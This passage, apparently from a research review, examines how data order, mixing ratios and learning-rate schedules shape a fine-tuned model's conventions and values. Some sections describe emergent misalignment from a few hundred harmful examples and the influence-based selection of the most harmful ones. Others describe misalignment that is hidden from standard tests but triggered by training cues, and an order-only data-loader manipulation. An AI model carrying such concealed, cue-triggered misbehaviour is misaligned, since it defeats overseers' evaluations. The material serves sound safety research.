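Under shuffled training, the share fell by 0.141 when the ratio changed, close to the predicted 0.167, but the ratio had little effect under blocked training. The drop under shuffled training was larger than the spread among Chen's well-mixed orders of the plus-one corpus under the same kind of schedule, where the share stayed between 0.41 and 0.49.

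Both shuffled models used words somewhat less than predicted. Chen attributes this to a preference for numerals left over from pretraining. Models that Chen trained on numerals alone never produced a matching spelled-out answer in eight runs, so the fine-tuning started from a strong habit and may have stopped before fully overcoming it. Results from the plus-one corpus support this explanation, because the model fell back on its pretrained convention more often for problems it only sometimes solved.

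The evidence for the explanation is still thin. The formula's prediction at 2:1 is off by only 0.021, about one contrast floor, which could be noise. Results from two ratios also aren't enough to distinguish a leftover preference from some other failure of the formula. Chen acknowledges this and suggests adding a 4:1 mix to see whether the share keeps falling at the predicted rate.

If the result extends to values, training on a balanced set of answers won't necessarily make a model neutral. A chat model that already favours congestion charges would probably still lean towards them after training on equal numbers of supporting and opposing answers. It therefore makes sense to measure the model's stance before fine-tuning, and to compare its stance afterwards with that starting point as well as with the mixing ratio.

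### When there is too little to learn from

Chen had planned to test a 3:1 mix but dropped it because the model could not learn the minority convention from so few examples. When trained on spelled-out answers alone, the model matched that form on 21.1% of its attempts with 720 examples, 5.5% with 468 and none with 234. Below some quantity, the mixture formula no longer describes the result of training, because a convention that makes up a quarter of the data doesn't appear in the model's answers if the run is too short to teach it.

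The threshold depends on the training settings as well as the number of examples, since the model learned the form much better from the same 720 examples at a higher learning rate. A developer who sees no effect from a small amount of contradicting material has shown only that it was too little for that run, and the same amount might have an effect with more epochs.

A few hundred examples may still be enough to shift a model's values. The model had to learn to spell out its answers, because it never did so without training. Examples that contradict a value may instead strengthen a disposition the model already has from pretraining, which could take much less training.

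Fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful data can make its behaviour broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers first observed it in models trained to write insecure code, which then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Harmless versions of such datasets don't produce comparable behaviour, so further training alone doesn't cause it.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful data it takes to misalign a model. The researchers trained OLMo 3 7B-SFT, an openly released chat model, for one epoch on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 unrelated or loosely related questions ten times each, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 9. About 45% scored below 3, which the researchers counted as misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the data (295 examples)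 produced a slightly higher rate than training on the full set. One percent was not enough in a single pass, but repeating the most influential 1% (59 examples) for as many training steps as the full run reproduced most of the misalignment.

Training on 295 examples of bad advice changed a model's behaviour across many subjects, while training on 234 spelled-out answers didn't even teach a model that format. The experiments used different models, training methods and learning rates, so they can't show precisely how much harder one behaviour is to teach than the other. They do show that a threshold found for an answer convention can't serve as a safe limit for harmful data.

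### Harmful examples differ in influence

Paulo and colleagues also found that the misalignment rate depended heavily on which examples were chosen. Training on one selection of 5% gave a rate of about 20%, and training on another gave up to 60%.

They made these selections by estimating each example's influence. They computed a gradient from the misaligned model's answers, which points towards the weight changes that would make such answers more likely, and compared it with the gradient from each training example. If the two point in similar directions, a training step on that example should also make misaligned answers more likely elsewhere. These scores are approximate, so the researchers checked them by retraining models on filtered data, with twelve runs for each filter.

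Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed the 45% misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth reduced it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The less influential examples were apparently diluting the effect of the others, but a model trained on them alone still became misaligned. The ranking was informative in the middle as well as at the extremes. When the researchers trained a model on each tenth of the ranked data, the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential gave one about 20 points below.

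Searching the data for the most harmful-looking advice would not have found all the important examples. When Paulo and colleagues removed the fifth of the data that WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, rated most harmful, the misalignment rate did not change significantly. Influence scores computed with one model helped to filter data for others, but worked best for the model that had produced them.

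Examples differ in their influence on general behaviour partly because some teach the narrow task less well. Training on the least influential fifth also reduced bad advice within the training subject, from about 95% to slightly below 80%.

Even if a developer mixes equal numbers of examples of two conflicting values, a finite training run could favour one value because its answers are more influential. A similar problem could arise if a shuffle happens to place the most influential answers near the end. Paulo and colleagues trained on three shuffles of each filtered dataset but averaged over them, so their results don't show whether the position of influential examples matters.

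### One opposing rule or many

Answers that oppose congestion charges may all give the same argument, such as that the charges are unfair to poorer drivers, or they may give incompatible reasons. In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) studied a mathematical version of this difference by training small language models from scratch on step-by-step solutions, half of them correct and half wrong. In one corpus, the mistakes were random, such as a wrong sign at an arbitrary step. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem contained the same mistake, such as calculating a × b as a × (b − 1).

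Krestnikov first measured how often a model gave the correct solution a higher probability than one incorrect alternative. It did so in 83% of pairs with random mistakes, but in only 47% to 53%, roughly chance, with a single consistent mistake. The proposed explanation is that a model has to memorise random errors one at a time, while a false rule is as easy to represent as a true one.

Krestnikov also claimed in the first version of the work that competing false rules restore the preference for truth, but has since withdrawn the claim because the measure was flawed. In that version, the correct solution won 47% of comparisons with one false rule and 88% with ten, with the largest rise between one and two. Chen cites this result as evidence that a second competing rule restores most of the preference.

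Suppose half the solutions are correct and two false rules produce a quarter each. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 and each false answer 0.25. The correct answer wins every pairwise comparison because the false solutions are split between two rules, even though the model has no bias toward truth.

The revised version avoids this by comparing the correct answer with all the false answers the error process could have produced. A model with no preference gives the correct answer 50% of the probability on this measure. Greater variety among the false rules still raised the pairwise score, by 32 percentage points in one experiment, but the correct answer's share of the probability stayed flat or fell.

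A smaller effect of consistency remains. In Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model, the correct answer held 59% of the probability against random mistakes and about 50% against a consistent false rule. The difference also appeared in models with up to three billion parameters, where the correct answer held 55% to 57% against random mistakes. The correct answer was somewhat more probable than one false rule of a different construction, so the effect of consistency may vary between rules.

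When both sides were consistent, the model's preference depended largely on how much of each the corpus contained. Krestnikov found that when a false rule made up 60% of the corpus, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when it made up 80%, in 90%. Vote-splitting can't explain these figures, because each problem had only one false answer.

In value training, answers that oppose a value for incompatible reasons might together keep almost as much probability as answers that oppose it for one shared reason, even if none of them is the model's most likely answer. This is an inference from models that learned arithmetic from scratch, with no pretrained values to overcome. The model's apparent values would then depend on how the developer samples its answers. Krestnikov's largest model in the main experiments, always taking the most probable next character, solved 53% of problems after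 training with random mistakes and 36% after training with consistent ones. Part of that gap may arise because random mistakes split the probability among many wrong answers, rather than because the model has a stronger preference for the truth. A test of values should therefore add up the probability of all the answers on each side before comparing them.

### Marking which convention applies

A developer can also remove the conflict by specifying in each prompt which answer to give. Chen rebuilt the corpus of numerals and spelled-out answers so that each prompt contained a marker naming the required form. The model can then learn p_A for prompts with one marker and p_B for prompts with the other, instead of a compromise between them.

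Adding markers nearly eliminated the effect of order. Without markers, blocked and shuffled training differed by 0.0985 in accuracy on the convention trained last, or 5.16 contrast floors. With markers, they differed by 0.0006, or 0.03 contrast floors. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, markers reduced the difference from 4.58 contrast floors to 0.66.

The marker also let the model use most of its ability. Without the marker, the model solved 0.373 of the questions under one convention or the other, but its accuracy averaged over the two answer keys was 0.186, half that figure, as expected if it chose between the conventions at random. With the marker, average accuracy rose to 0.326.

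However, a marker can only select a convention the model has learned. A model trained only on marked spelled-out answers still gave a correct numeral in 38% of attempts when the marker indicated numerals, because it knew them from pretraining. A model trained only on marked numerals gave a correct spelled-out answer in just 0.25% of attempts when the marker indicated words. This probably explains why average accuracy stayed below 0.373, but Chen hasn't ruled out that the remaining problems are harder.

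### Marking harmful behaviour

Every prompt to Chen's models contained a marker, both during and after training. Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to harmful behaviour, but uses the marker only in training. The marker is an instruction that calls for the unwanted behaviour. Developers hope the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this by training models on insecure code with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. After training, the models showed no emergent misalignment with an ordinary system prompt or without one. But they had still learned the harmful behaviour, which returned when the prompt described them as evil and, to some degree, when it described them as writing insecure code. Even a prompt that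 described them as writing secure code could trigger it.

Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation prompting works better when the instruction strongly elicits the unwanted behaviour before training. In their simplified explanation, training rewards a certain level of the behaviour. If the instruction already produces that level, the model has little left to learn, so training causes less change that could carry over to other prompts. Ideally, the instruction should not affect the desired behaviour that the same data are meant to teach.

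An instruction that elicits a given trait can be hard to find. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to produce either the narrow harmful behaviour or the broader misalignment in the original model, possibly because it refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rephrasings of one prompt and got a stronger response by asking for a villainous advisor. When prompting couldn't elicit a trait, the instructions were weak from the start. A developer can easily check this by trying the instruction on the model before fine-tuning.

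A more serious limitation is that the harmful behaviour may remain hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested inoculation prompting, dilution with good data and later training on good data. All three often removed misalignment from standard tests, but it still appeared when the prompt contained cues from the harmful training examples, sometimes even when the cue looked insignificant. The interventions did make harmful answers less frequent when the cues were present. The experiments were small and artificial, but they show that a model can pass tests with ordinary prompts and still have learned a harmful behaviour.

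The result for diluted data also shows a problem with applying the mixture formula to values, because the formula assumes that nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two sources. If harmful examples have a recognisable subject or style, the model can learn to behave badly in that context and well elsewhere. Adding good examples then may not reduce bad behaviour proportionally in every context.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes making the marker more specific by adding the inoculation instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted behaviour. The clean examples get a variety of other prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated statements and negations of the instruction. The negations matter because they pair good behaviour with prompts that resemble the marker. The paper reports that this narrows the range of prompts that bring the unwanted behaviour back, while preserving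 the traits the developer wants. The method requires the developer to know which examples are bad, which may be difficult in a large dataset.

Data can also contain markers that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful training data in a different format but kept the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into a programming exercise whose solution contained the same advice. Misalignment on the usual test questions fell by an average of 52.5% across models and datasets. They also found that a model was less likely to answer a prompt harmfully the further the prompt was from its training data, as measured by the original model's internal activations (average rank correlation −0.73). The exact strength of this relationship is uncertain because the judge's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (correlation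 0.60).

If a developer took supporting answers about congestion charges from policy reports and opposing ones from online forums, the model might support the charges when asked formally and oppose them when asked casually. Testing it in only one style would suggest a settled value. It could also hide an effect of order, or make one look larger than it is, because the model's answers would depend partly on the style of the question. The test prompts should include both styles, and ideally each side's training answers should too.

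## Shuffling, alternating or training in blocks

The mix of examples determines which policy best fits contradictory data, but a finite training run may not reach that policy, and the order of the examples affects how close it gets. Chen measured this effect by training one model on the plus-one corpus in ten arrangements. As before, convention A is the correct answer and convention B is that answer plus one.

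### From mixed batches to separate blocks

In the most mixed arrangement, each batch of 16 examples can contain both conventions. In the others, each batch comes from a single source, A or B. These batches may be in random order, or the sources may alternate at each step or in blocks of up to 54 steps. One pass through either source takes 54 steps, so with blocks of 54 the model sees all of A and then all of B, and goes through this cycle three times. In the most separated arrangement, it trains on A for three epochs, or 162 steps, before it sees any of B.

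The table gives the allocation share, which is the fraction of solved problems that the model answers under B. The learning rate fell to zero in all these runs, and each figure is an average over three seeds.

| Arrangement | Share under B |
|---|---|
| Both sources mixed within batches | 0.413 |
| Alternating every step | 0.449 |
| Single-source batches in random order | 0.425 |
| Blocks of 3 steps | 0.413 |
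| Blocks of 6 steps | 0.436 |
| Blocks of 9 steps | 0.414 |
| Blocks of 18 steps | 0.426 |
| Blocks of 27 steps | 0.407 |
| Blocks of 54 steps | 0.492 |
| All of A, then all of B | 0.869 |

The share shows no trend for blocks of up to 27 steps (432 examples). It is highest with alternation at every step and lowest with 27-step blocks. Recency would produce the reverse, since every run ends on B. The values differ by at most 0.042, which is too little for Chen to detect reliably with three seeds. Chen also compared the variation between arrangements with the variation between seeds of the same arrangement, using an intraclass correlation, which is zero when the arrangement explains none of the variation. The estimate was −0.08 (95% interval −0.41 to +0.17). A small effect of block length could therefore have gone undetected.

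The rise at 54 steps is less certain than it looks from the average, because one of the three runs had a share of 0.424, which is within the range of the shorter blocks. The other two had shares of 0.526 and 0.527. The jump to 0.869 does not have this problem, since it is about 20 contrast floors above the 54-step average.

The same pattern appeared on a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Full separation gave a share of 0.891, while the other nine arrangements gave shares between 0.424 and 0.479. On this model the 54-step blocks did not stand out. Chen also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the corpus of numerals and spelled-out answers, in which neither form is wrong, with four block lengths from 1 to 45 steps. The shares for these block lengths differed by only 0.037.

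The share begins to climb steeply somewhere between 54 and 162 steps, but nobody knows where. Longer blocks have to run across epochs, and the only way Chen found to build them was to put three copies of the data in one file and train on it in a single pass. Models trained that way solved fewer problems, which is why Chen had already discarded one comparison. The result supports a contrast between two regimes but doesn't establish a safe maximum block length.

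A developer can train in blocks by accident. If one file holds answers that support congestion charges and a second holds answers that oppose them, a developer who joins the files in that order and trains for one epoch without shuffling will put all the opposing answers after all the supporting ones. With five thousand answers on each side and 16 per batch, each block would last about 312 steps, nearly twice as long as Chen's.

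### Reversing the order

To test whether the model favored the plus-one answers because they came last or because they had a stronger effect regardless of order, Chen also trained on all of B and then all of A. The share fell to 0.034, while the fraction of problems solved under either convention changed by only 0.002. Because of the scoring drift described earlier, the true share could be anywhere from 0.000 to 0.092, still far below one half.

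The reversed run ended at a share of 0.034, 0.466 below an even split, and the original ended at 0.869, 0.369 above it. Chen does not interpret the difference between these distances because the drift could account for part of it. Each blocked run ended almost exactly where its last source alone would have taken the model (0.04 for A and 0.87 for B), with no sign of primacy. This suggests that the distances differ because the model starts with a preference for correct answers, rather than because of any asymmetry of order.

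Chen also reversed the order of the 54-step blocks so that the run ended on A. Accuracy under A rose by 0.085 and accuracy under B fell by 0.088, so their sum barely changed. Reversing the order of 27-step blocks had no visible effect, as expected if grouping examples into blocks of that length does not affect the final model.

This smaller reversal was less clear in other settings. With numerals and spelled-out answers, reversing 45-step blocks moved the two accuracies in opposite directions, but only by about 0.02 each, roughly one contrast floor. On Qwen3-8B-Base, reversing the 54-step blocks raised both accuracies slightly. Chen points out that the 54-step blocks had produced no shift on that model, so there was nothing to reverse. That is reasonable, but it means the test is not evidence for or against recency on that model.

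### Why the endpoint depends on the last block

During each block, the gradient moves the model towards one convention, and the next block moves it back towards the other. The model stays near the middle if the blocks are short, but long blocks move it far in each direction, so its final behaviour depends on when training stops. On this account, blocked training is the extreme case of alternation, with only one block per convention, and the model finishes at its furthest point towards the second.

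The single-weight model from the opening section makes the relation exact. With steps that cover a hundredth of the remaining distance, and after many alternating blocks of L steps, the weight ends each opposing block at some value −x and each supporting block at +x. A supporting block shrinks the distance to +1 by the factor r = 0.99^L, so

1 − x = r(1 + x), which gives x = (1 − r)/(1 + r).

The value of x is 0.005 for blocks of one step, 0.13 for 27 steps, 0.26 for 54 and 0.67 for 162. The weight ends at +x if training stops after a supporting block and at −x if it stops after an opposing one, so reversing the order of the blocks changes only the sign.

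This toy model keeps a constant step size, so it already swings at block lengths where Chen's shares are flat. In Chen's runs with shorter blocks, the learning rate had nearly reached zero by the last block, so that block could move the model only slightly in either direction.

Chen formed this explanation after seeing the results for different block lengths, so its fit to those results is weak evidence. The prediction for the reversed 54-step run is stronger evidence because Chen made it before training the models.

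In a blocked run, the second source can change a model's convention quickly. Chen took a model that had finished training on A and saved it every four steps as it trained on B. The share of answers following B's convention rose from 0.03 to 0.72 by step 54, with most of the change between steps 12 and 32. About 500 examples from B, given at a fresh learning rate, were therefore enough to change the convention of most answers.

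In the first four steps, the fraction of problems solved under either convention fell from 0.49 to 0.35, while the share hardly moved. The fraction then recovered to 0.42 by step 54. Since an answer under either convention counts as solved, the additional failures must have matched neither. The model may have briefly lost some ability, or it may have written answers that the scoring software could not read, but Chen did not keep the answers, so we can't check. A developer who tests a model just after switching to a new source could mistake this temporary drop for lasting damage.

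### Explanations that failed

Before running these experiments, Chen expected order to matter because it determines which examples share a batch. When a batch contains both conventions, their opposing gradients partly cancel before the weights are updated, which can't happen when the whole batch comes from one source. This explanation was plausible because published advice conflicts on whether to limit each batch to one source.

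Training on single-source batches in random order separates the effect of batch purity from that of long blocks. Models trained this way matched the plus-one answers on 22.4% of attempts, compared with 21.8% for mixed batches and 44.5% for blocked training. Purity therefore accounted for about 3% of the difference between mixed and blocked training.

Chen's second candidate explanation was the optimiser's memory. AdamW, the version of Adam used in these runs, keeps a running average of gradients over roughly the last ten steps. Gradients from the two sources could cancel within that average when blocks were shorter than this, so order would begin to matter at block lengths of about ten steps. Another explanation placed the onset near 14 steps. The shares stayed flat through 27 steps, past both predicted lengths.

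Optimiser memory can still make training sensitive to order in another way. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) finds that memory makes the difference between two orders of the same batches proportional to the learning rate, rather than to its square as in plain gradient descent. Chen thinks the two findings are compatible, because memory may add variation between runs without moving the average towards either convention. If so, a developer who compares two shuffles with one run each will see differences unrelated to which source came last.

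A third idea came from numerical analysis, where symmetric sequences often cancel errors that depend on order. One could train on half of A, all of B and then the rest of A, instead of on A and then B. Chen tested this only in a simple linear model, where the outcome of joint training can be calculated exactly. The symmetric sequence typically ended almost four times as far from that outcome as ordinary blocked training did. Making the steps 16 times smaller barely changed either distance, so the problem was the long blocks, not the step size. On this evidence, splitting one side of a values dataset around the other is no substitute for mixing them.

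### Predicting the better order from gradients

Training in both orders doubles the cost, so it would help to predict the result in advance. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients on the two sources at the starting weights. The Hessian H_B is the matrix that describes how the gradient on B changes as the weights move. A step of size η on A moves the weights by −ηg_A, which changes the gradient on B from g_B to approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. The following step on B therefore contributes an extra η²H_B g_A. Taking the steps in the other order contributes an extra η²H_A g_B instead, so the final weights differ by approximately

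η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

The bracketed expression is called a commutator. In the toy model, the step size is 0.1, g_A = −1, g_B = 1 and both Hessians are 1, so the formula gives 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02. This is exactly the difference between the earlier two-step endpoints, −0.01 and +0.01.

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) uses this to predict performance. The user chooses a target, such as summarisation accuracy, and computes the gradient g_E of the loss on it. The score is the inner product of g_E with the commutator. A negative score predicts that training on A first will give the lower target loss, and a positive score predicts that training on B first will. Computing the score doesn't require the full Hessian, and it takes less compute than trying both orders once each source has more than three or four steps.

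With one step on each source, the score identified the better order in 98.1% of 480 SFT comparisons, where the sources were categories of ordinary instructions, and 98.9% of 356 DPO comparisons, where they were subsets of preference data. With 20 steps on each source, accuracy fell to 73.1% for SFT and 72.2% for DPO. In a longer series on Llama-3.2-1B, using ordinary text from different domains, accuracy was 93.0% at one step, 81.5% at 20 and 65.3% at 50.

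This decline occurs because the score uses gradients and curvature at the starting weights, and both change during training. The term the score captures grows roughly as (ηk)², where k is the number of steps on each source, and the largest term it omits grows as (ηk)³. The relative error therefore grows in proportion to k, and the omitted terms can eventually reverse the prediction. The formula also assumes an optimiser without memory. With AdamW and 20 steps, Sweeney's score was right 57.1% of the time, not much better than guessing.

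Chen tried a similar score on the mathematics corpora, with 162 to 324 steps in each block. The score's predictions tended to run opposite to the results, with rank correlations of −0.54 and −0.60, so it is unreliable for the long blocks in which Chen found a large effect. This does not refute Sweeney, whose experiments used much shorter blocks and mostly trained only 1–2% of the model's weights.

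For directly opposed values, the formula predicts recency in short runs. Suppose the target is support, and the gradients on supporting and opposing answers are equal and opposite, so g_B = −g_A. The score becomes g_A·(H_A + H_B)g_A, which is positive wherever the combined loss curves upwards along g_A, as it does in the toy model. A positive score favours training on the supporting answers last. This is an inference from the algebra, since Sweeney's sources were different tasks, not opposite answers to the same question.

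Opposed gradients also make it harder to measure how strongly order matters. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) uses a normalised version of the commutator and warns that it becomes unstable when the two gradients nearly cancel. A large value can then mean that order has a large effect, that the combined effect of the two steps is close to zero, or both. A developer using this measure to find conflicts in a dataset could get the largest values from pairs whose order makes little practical difference.

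### Uneven transfer between sources

Two sources may also affect each other unequally when a model trains on them together. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) generated eight kinds of exercise from one collection of neuroscience papers. They fine-tuned models on different mixtures of 6,000 examples each, leaving out the kind of exercise they wanted to test.

Compared with an average source, definitions raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require several facts, by 5.3 percentage points, while multi-hop questions lowered its accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. The effects in the two directions differed clearly in 14 of the 28 pairs of exercises on this model and in 13 on Mistral-24B. In a few pairs, one direction clearly raised accuracy and the other clearly lowered it.

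These figures measure the effect of including a source in a mixture, so they don't show which source should come last. If definitions help with multi-hop questions, they might help most when they come early, as a foundation, or late, as a reminder. The mixture results fit both possibilities. The same problem could arise with opposed values. Answers against congestion charges might teach a model facts about traffic that also improve its arguments for them, while supporting answers might do little to improve its arguments against them. Only training in both orders would show whether the position of those answers also mattered.

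### When a fixed order made learning possible

In Chen's experiments, order changed how the model wrote answers it could already find. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a much larger effect, in which order determined whether a network learned the task at all. LeDoux trained small networks from scratch on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit (here 9,973), as hours do on a clock.

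All the networks trained on the same 0.3% of the possible inputs, each in one of four kinds of order. Networks reached 99.5% accuracy on new inputs after 487 epochs when the order followed a regular pattern, and after 659 epochs when it was random but fixed. With a freshly randomised order, a network reached only 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. The fourth order, which LeDoux designed to work against learning, prevented it entirely.

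LeDoux's explanation uses the same interaction between steps as the commutator, in which each step changes the gradient that the next batch produces. When the order is fixed, many of these changes can point the same way, so their total grows in proportion to the number of steps. When the order is random, they point in different directions, and the total grows only with the square root of that number. Over 10,000 steps, changes of one unit each would add up to 10,000 units in the first case and about 100 in the second. LeDoux also found that, even with random ordering, the order-dependent part of the gradient made up about 85% of the cumulative gradient norm in each epoch. On this account, shuffling makes the effects of order cancel across steps but doesn't remove them from individual steps.

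The networks' internal solutions support the claim that order carried information. The networks represented the numbers with periodic functions, and the main frequency corresponded to the structure of the training order. This frequency was the same in every seed LeDoux tested. No single example contained it, so it must have come from the relation between successive examples.

Chen attributes the difference between the two studies to pretraining. A new network has no learned structure for the order to overcome, so a regular sequence can shape how it solves the task. A pretrained model can already do arithmetic and write answers, so the order mainly affects what pretraining did not settle, such as which of two conventions to use. Chen predicts that order effects will shrink as pretraining increases.

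The pretraining explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish it. LeDoux's networks were small and trained for hundreds of epochs, whereas Chen's model had seven billion parameters and trained for three. If the effect of a fixed order builds up through repetition, the number of epochs alone could account for much of the gap. The experiments also measured different outcomes, since LeDoux tested accuracy on a single rule that all the examples followed, while Chen mainly tested which of the contradictory examples the model sided with. A fairer test would fine-tune checkpoints from different points in one model's pretraining on the same conflicting examples, with the same orders and number of epochs.

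Until someone runs that test, LeDoux's result is a reason not to assume that order can only have a small effect, but it isn't evidence that a carefully chosen sequence of examples could give a pretrained model a new value.

Both authors conclude that a security review of individual training examples cannot reveal a harmful order, since every example may be legitimate. In Chen's runs, changing only the order in which the model received single-source batches raised the rate of plus-one answers from 22% to 45%. Someone who controlled the data-loading program could have made that change without editing any text. An audit of training data should therefore record both the examples and the order in which the model received them.

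### Order in ordinary instruction data

Most fine-tuning data contain no deliberate contradictions or sequences designed to teach a mathematical pattern. Ju, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Training Imbalance in LLM Fine-Tuning via Selective Parameter Merging*, report that the order of examples in SFT can still produce training imbalances that may reduce performance. To address this, they fine-tune several models on the data in different orders and merge their weights into one model. Selecting parameters from the different models outperformed the usual weighted average on five datasets.

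Chen interprets the success of merging as a sign that the models differed mainly in ways that merging can remove, as the averaging argument would suggest. This result is consistent with the mathematics experiments but does not replicate them, because ordinary instruction data do not contain two matched conventions that a model must choose between.

Merging is also an uncertain remedy for opposed values. If one model supports congestion charges and another opposes them, the merged model might give mixed answers, but it might also answer like one of the original models or become less coherent. Ju and colleagues' results do not show which would happen. Someone who only wants to avoid favouring the last source can shuffle the examples, which takes one training run instead of several.

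### What this predicts for values

Chen lists conflicts outside mathematics as untested. If values behaved the same way, a model trained first on answers that support congestion charges and then on answers that oppose them would oppose the charges about as often as one trained only on the opposing answers. Reversing the blocks would lead the model to support the charges, and shuffling the examples would lead it to give mixed answers.

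This might not happen. Chen's model could switch conventions by making a small change at the end of an otherwise identical solution, but changing sides on congestion charges means giving different reasons and weighing fairness, cost and clean air differently. Some of the earlier reasoning may persist after the conclusion changes. A model could then oppose congestion charges after the second block while still favouring similar policies, such as higher parking fees. Tests should include these related questions, because if they covered only congestion charges, a reversal confined to that topic would look like complete recency.

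The switch might also take more or fewer examples than the roughly 500 that Chen's model needed. A model that already leans one way could return to that side quickly but be harder to move to the other. Measuring its stance every few steps after the source changes, in both orders, would distinguish a difference in speed from a difference in final stance.

### Order within a prompt

The order of examples can also influence a model without any training. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) placed sample exchanges in a prompt, some showing an assistant answering ordinary requests and others showing it answering harmful ones. The harmful examples influenced three of the four models most when placed last, while order had little effect on the fourth. Mixing the two kinds had an intermediate effect, as mixing the two conventions did in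 Chen's training runs. This is only an analogy, because Dai and Patel did not change the models' weights.

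## How the learning-rate schedule changes the effect of order

In the runs that compared block lengths, the learning rate always fell to zero by the end. Coming last therefore favored the last source, but the model also took its smallest steps on that source. The schedule partly determines which effect is larger.

### The same order with three different results

This illustration uses a hypothetical model with one parameter, θ, which starts at 0. Value A has the loss ½(θ + 1)², which pulls θ towards −1, and value B has the loss ½(θ − 1)², which pulls it towards +1. The model takes 162 steps on A and then 162 on B, as in Chen's blocked runs.

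A step at learning rate η removes a fraction η of the remaining distance to the current target. A whole block therefore leaves a fraction r of the distance, where r is the product of (1 − η) over the steps in the block. After the first block the parameter is at −1 + r_A, which is 2 − r_A away from +1. After the second block it is at

θ = 1 − r_B(2 − r_A).

| Schedule | r_A | r_B | Final θ |
|---|---|---|---|
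| Constant at 0.01 | 0.196 | 0.196 | 1 − 0.196 × 1.804 = +0.65 |
| One linear fall from 0.01 to zero over 324 steps | 0.296 | 0.668 | 1 − 0.668 × 1.704 = −0.14 |
| A separate fall from 0.01 to zero for each value | 0.446 | 0.446 | 1 − 0.446 × 1.554 = +0.31 |

The order is the same in all three cases, but the model ends up on B's side in two of them and slightly on A's side in the other. When the rate falls only once, it averages 0.0075 during the steps on A and 0.0025 during the steps on B, so B doesn't fully undo what A did. The one-weight model in the opening section could show only recency because its step size never changed. A falling rate can produce primacy even when nothing the model built early in training protects the first value.

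A falling rate doesn't always favour the first value. If the single fall starts from 0.03 instead of 0.01, the parameter ends at +0.41, because even the reduced steps on B together move it past the midpoint. For runs of this length, the advantage switches from the first value to the second at a starting rate of about 0.015. A developer therefore needs to know the size and number of the steps, as well as the shape of the schedule, to tell which value has the advantage.

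### What Chen's bound says

Chen derives a general limit on how far alternating between two sources can move the final weights. The comparison is with an idealised run that follows the average gradient of the mix at every step, and so has no order. Let θ(T) be the weights at the end of the real run, θ̄(T) the weights at the end of the idealised one, and α the fraction of examples that come from A. If the run contains a whole number of cycles, then to a first approximation

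‖θ(T) − θ̄(T)‖ ≤ 2α(1 − α) · τ · max‖w(t)‖.

Here τ is the block period, the combined length of one A block and one B block. The other factor is the largest value of w(t), the weight that the final model can place on step t:

w(t) = Φ(T, t) · η(t) · Δ(t).

Δ(t) is the difference between the gradients on the two sources, η(t) is the learning rate, and Φ(T, t) describes how much of a small change made at step t remains after the rest of training. The data order affects only the block period, while the schedule affects only the weight.

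With a constant learning rate, the last examples can have the most influence on the final model, because their updates are as large as any others and no later training erodes them. When the rate decays to zero, the early updates are large, but much of the training that can erode them is still to come. The late updates are eroded less, but they are small.

In the one-parameter model, the two gradients always differ by 2. At a constant rate of 0.01, w(t) reaches 0.02 at the last step. With the single linear fall, it peaks at 0.0067 around step 144. For alternating blocks of 27 steps, τ is 54, so the bound is 0.54 at the constant rate and 0.18 with the linear fall. The actual final values are +0.13 and −0.03, respectively. The bound correctly ranks the two schedules by order effect, but in both cases it is several times the size of the actual value.

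Chen claims only that the bound gives a direction, and even that needs care because a smaller upper bound on an effect doesn't prove that the effect is smaller. Chen also notes that another measure based on the same weights can rank the two schedules the other way when later training erodes little. The bound is uninformative for fully blocked training because the period is then the whole run, and the formula gives a limit of 1.09 for a parameter that can't move more than 1 from its starting point.

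### Ten arrangements at a constant rate

Chen tested the prediction by rerunning the ten arrangements of the plus-one corpus with a constant learning rate. The data files, seeds, number of steps and peak rate were the same as before. The table shows the share of solved problems that the model answered under B, the plus-one convention, in these runs and in the earlier ones with a cosine schedule.

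| Arrangement | Cosine | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources mixed within batches | 0.413 | 0.363 |
| Alternating every step | 0.449 | 0.425 |
| Blocks of 9 steps | 0.414 | 0.450 |
| Blocks of 18 steps | 0.426 | 0.482 |
| Blocks of 27 steps | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| Single-source batches in random order | 0.425 | 0.585 |
| Blocks of 54 steps | 0.492 | 0.816 |
| All of A, then all of B | 0.869 | 0.850 |

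Blocks of 3 and 6 steps, which the table omits, gave shares of 0.451 and 0.459 at the constant rate. Across all arrangements except the 54-step blocks and the fully blocked run, the shares spanned only 0.042 under the cosine schedule but 0.222 at the constant rate, more than 11 times the contrast floor. The share for 54-step blocks rose from 0.492 under the cosine schedule to 0.816 at the constant rate, close to the result for full separation. A developer who finds alternating in 54-step blocks harmless under a cosine schedule therefore can't assume the same at a constant rate.

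The range of 0.222 is larger than the effect of block length alone, because its highest value comes from single-source batches in random order. Going from alternation at every step to 27-step blocks raised the share by 0.140. It is less clear why the random order produced such a high share. Batch purity accounted for almost none of the order effect under the cosine schedule, but it might matter more at a constant rate. A random sequence can also end by chance on several batches from one source, which would have more influence when the last steps are large.

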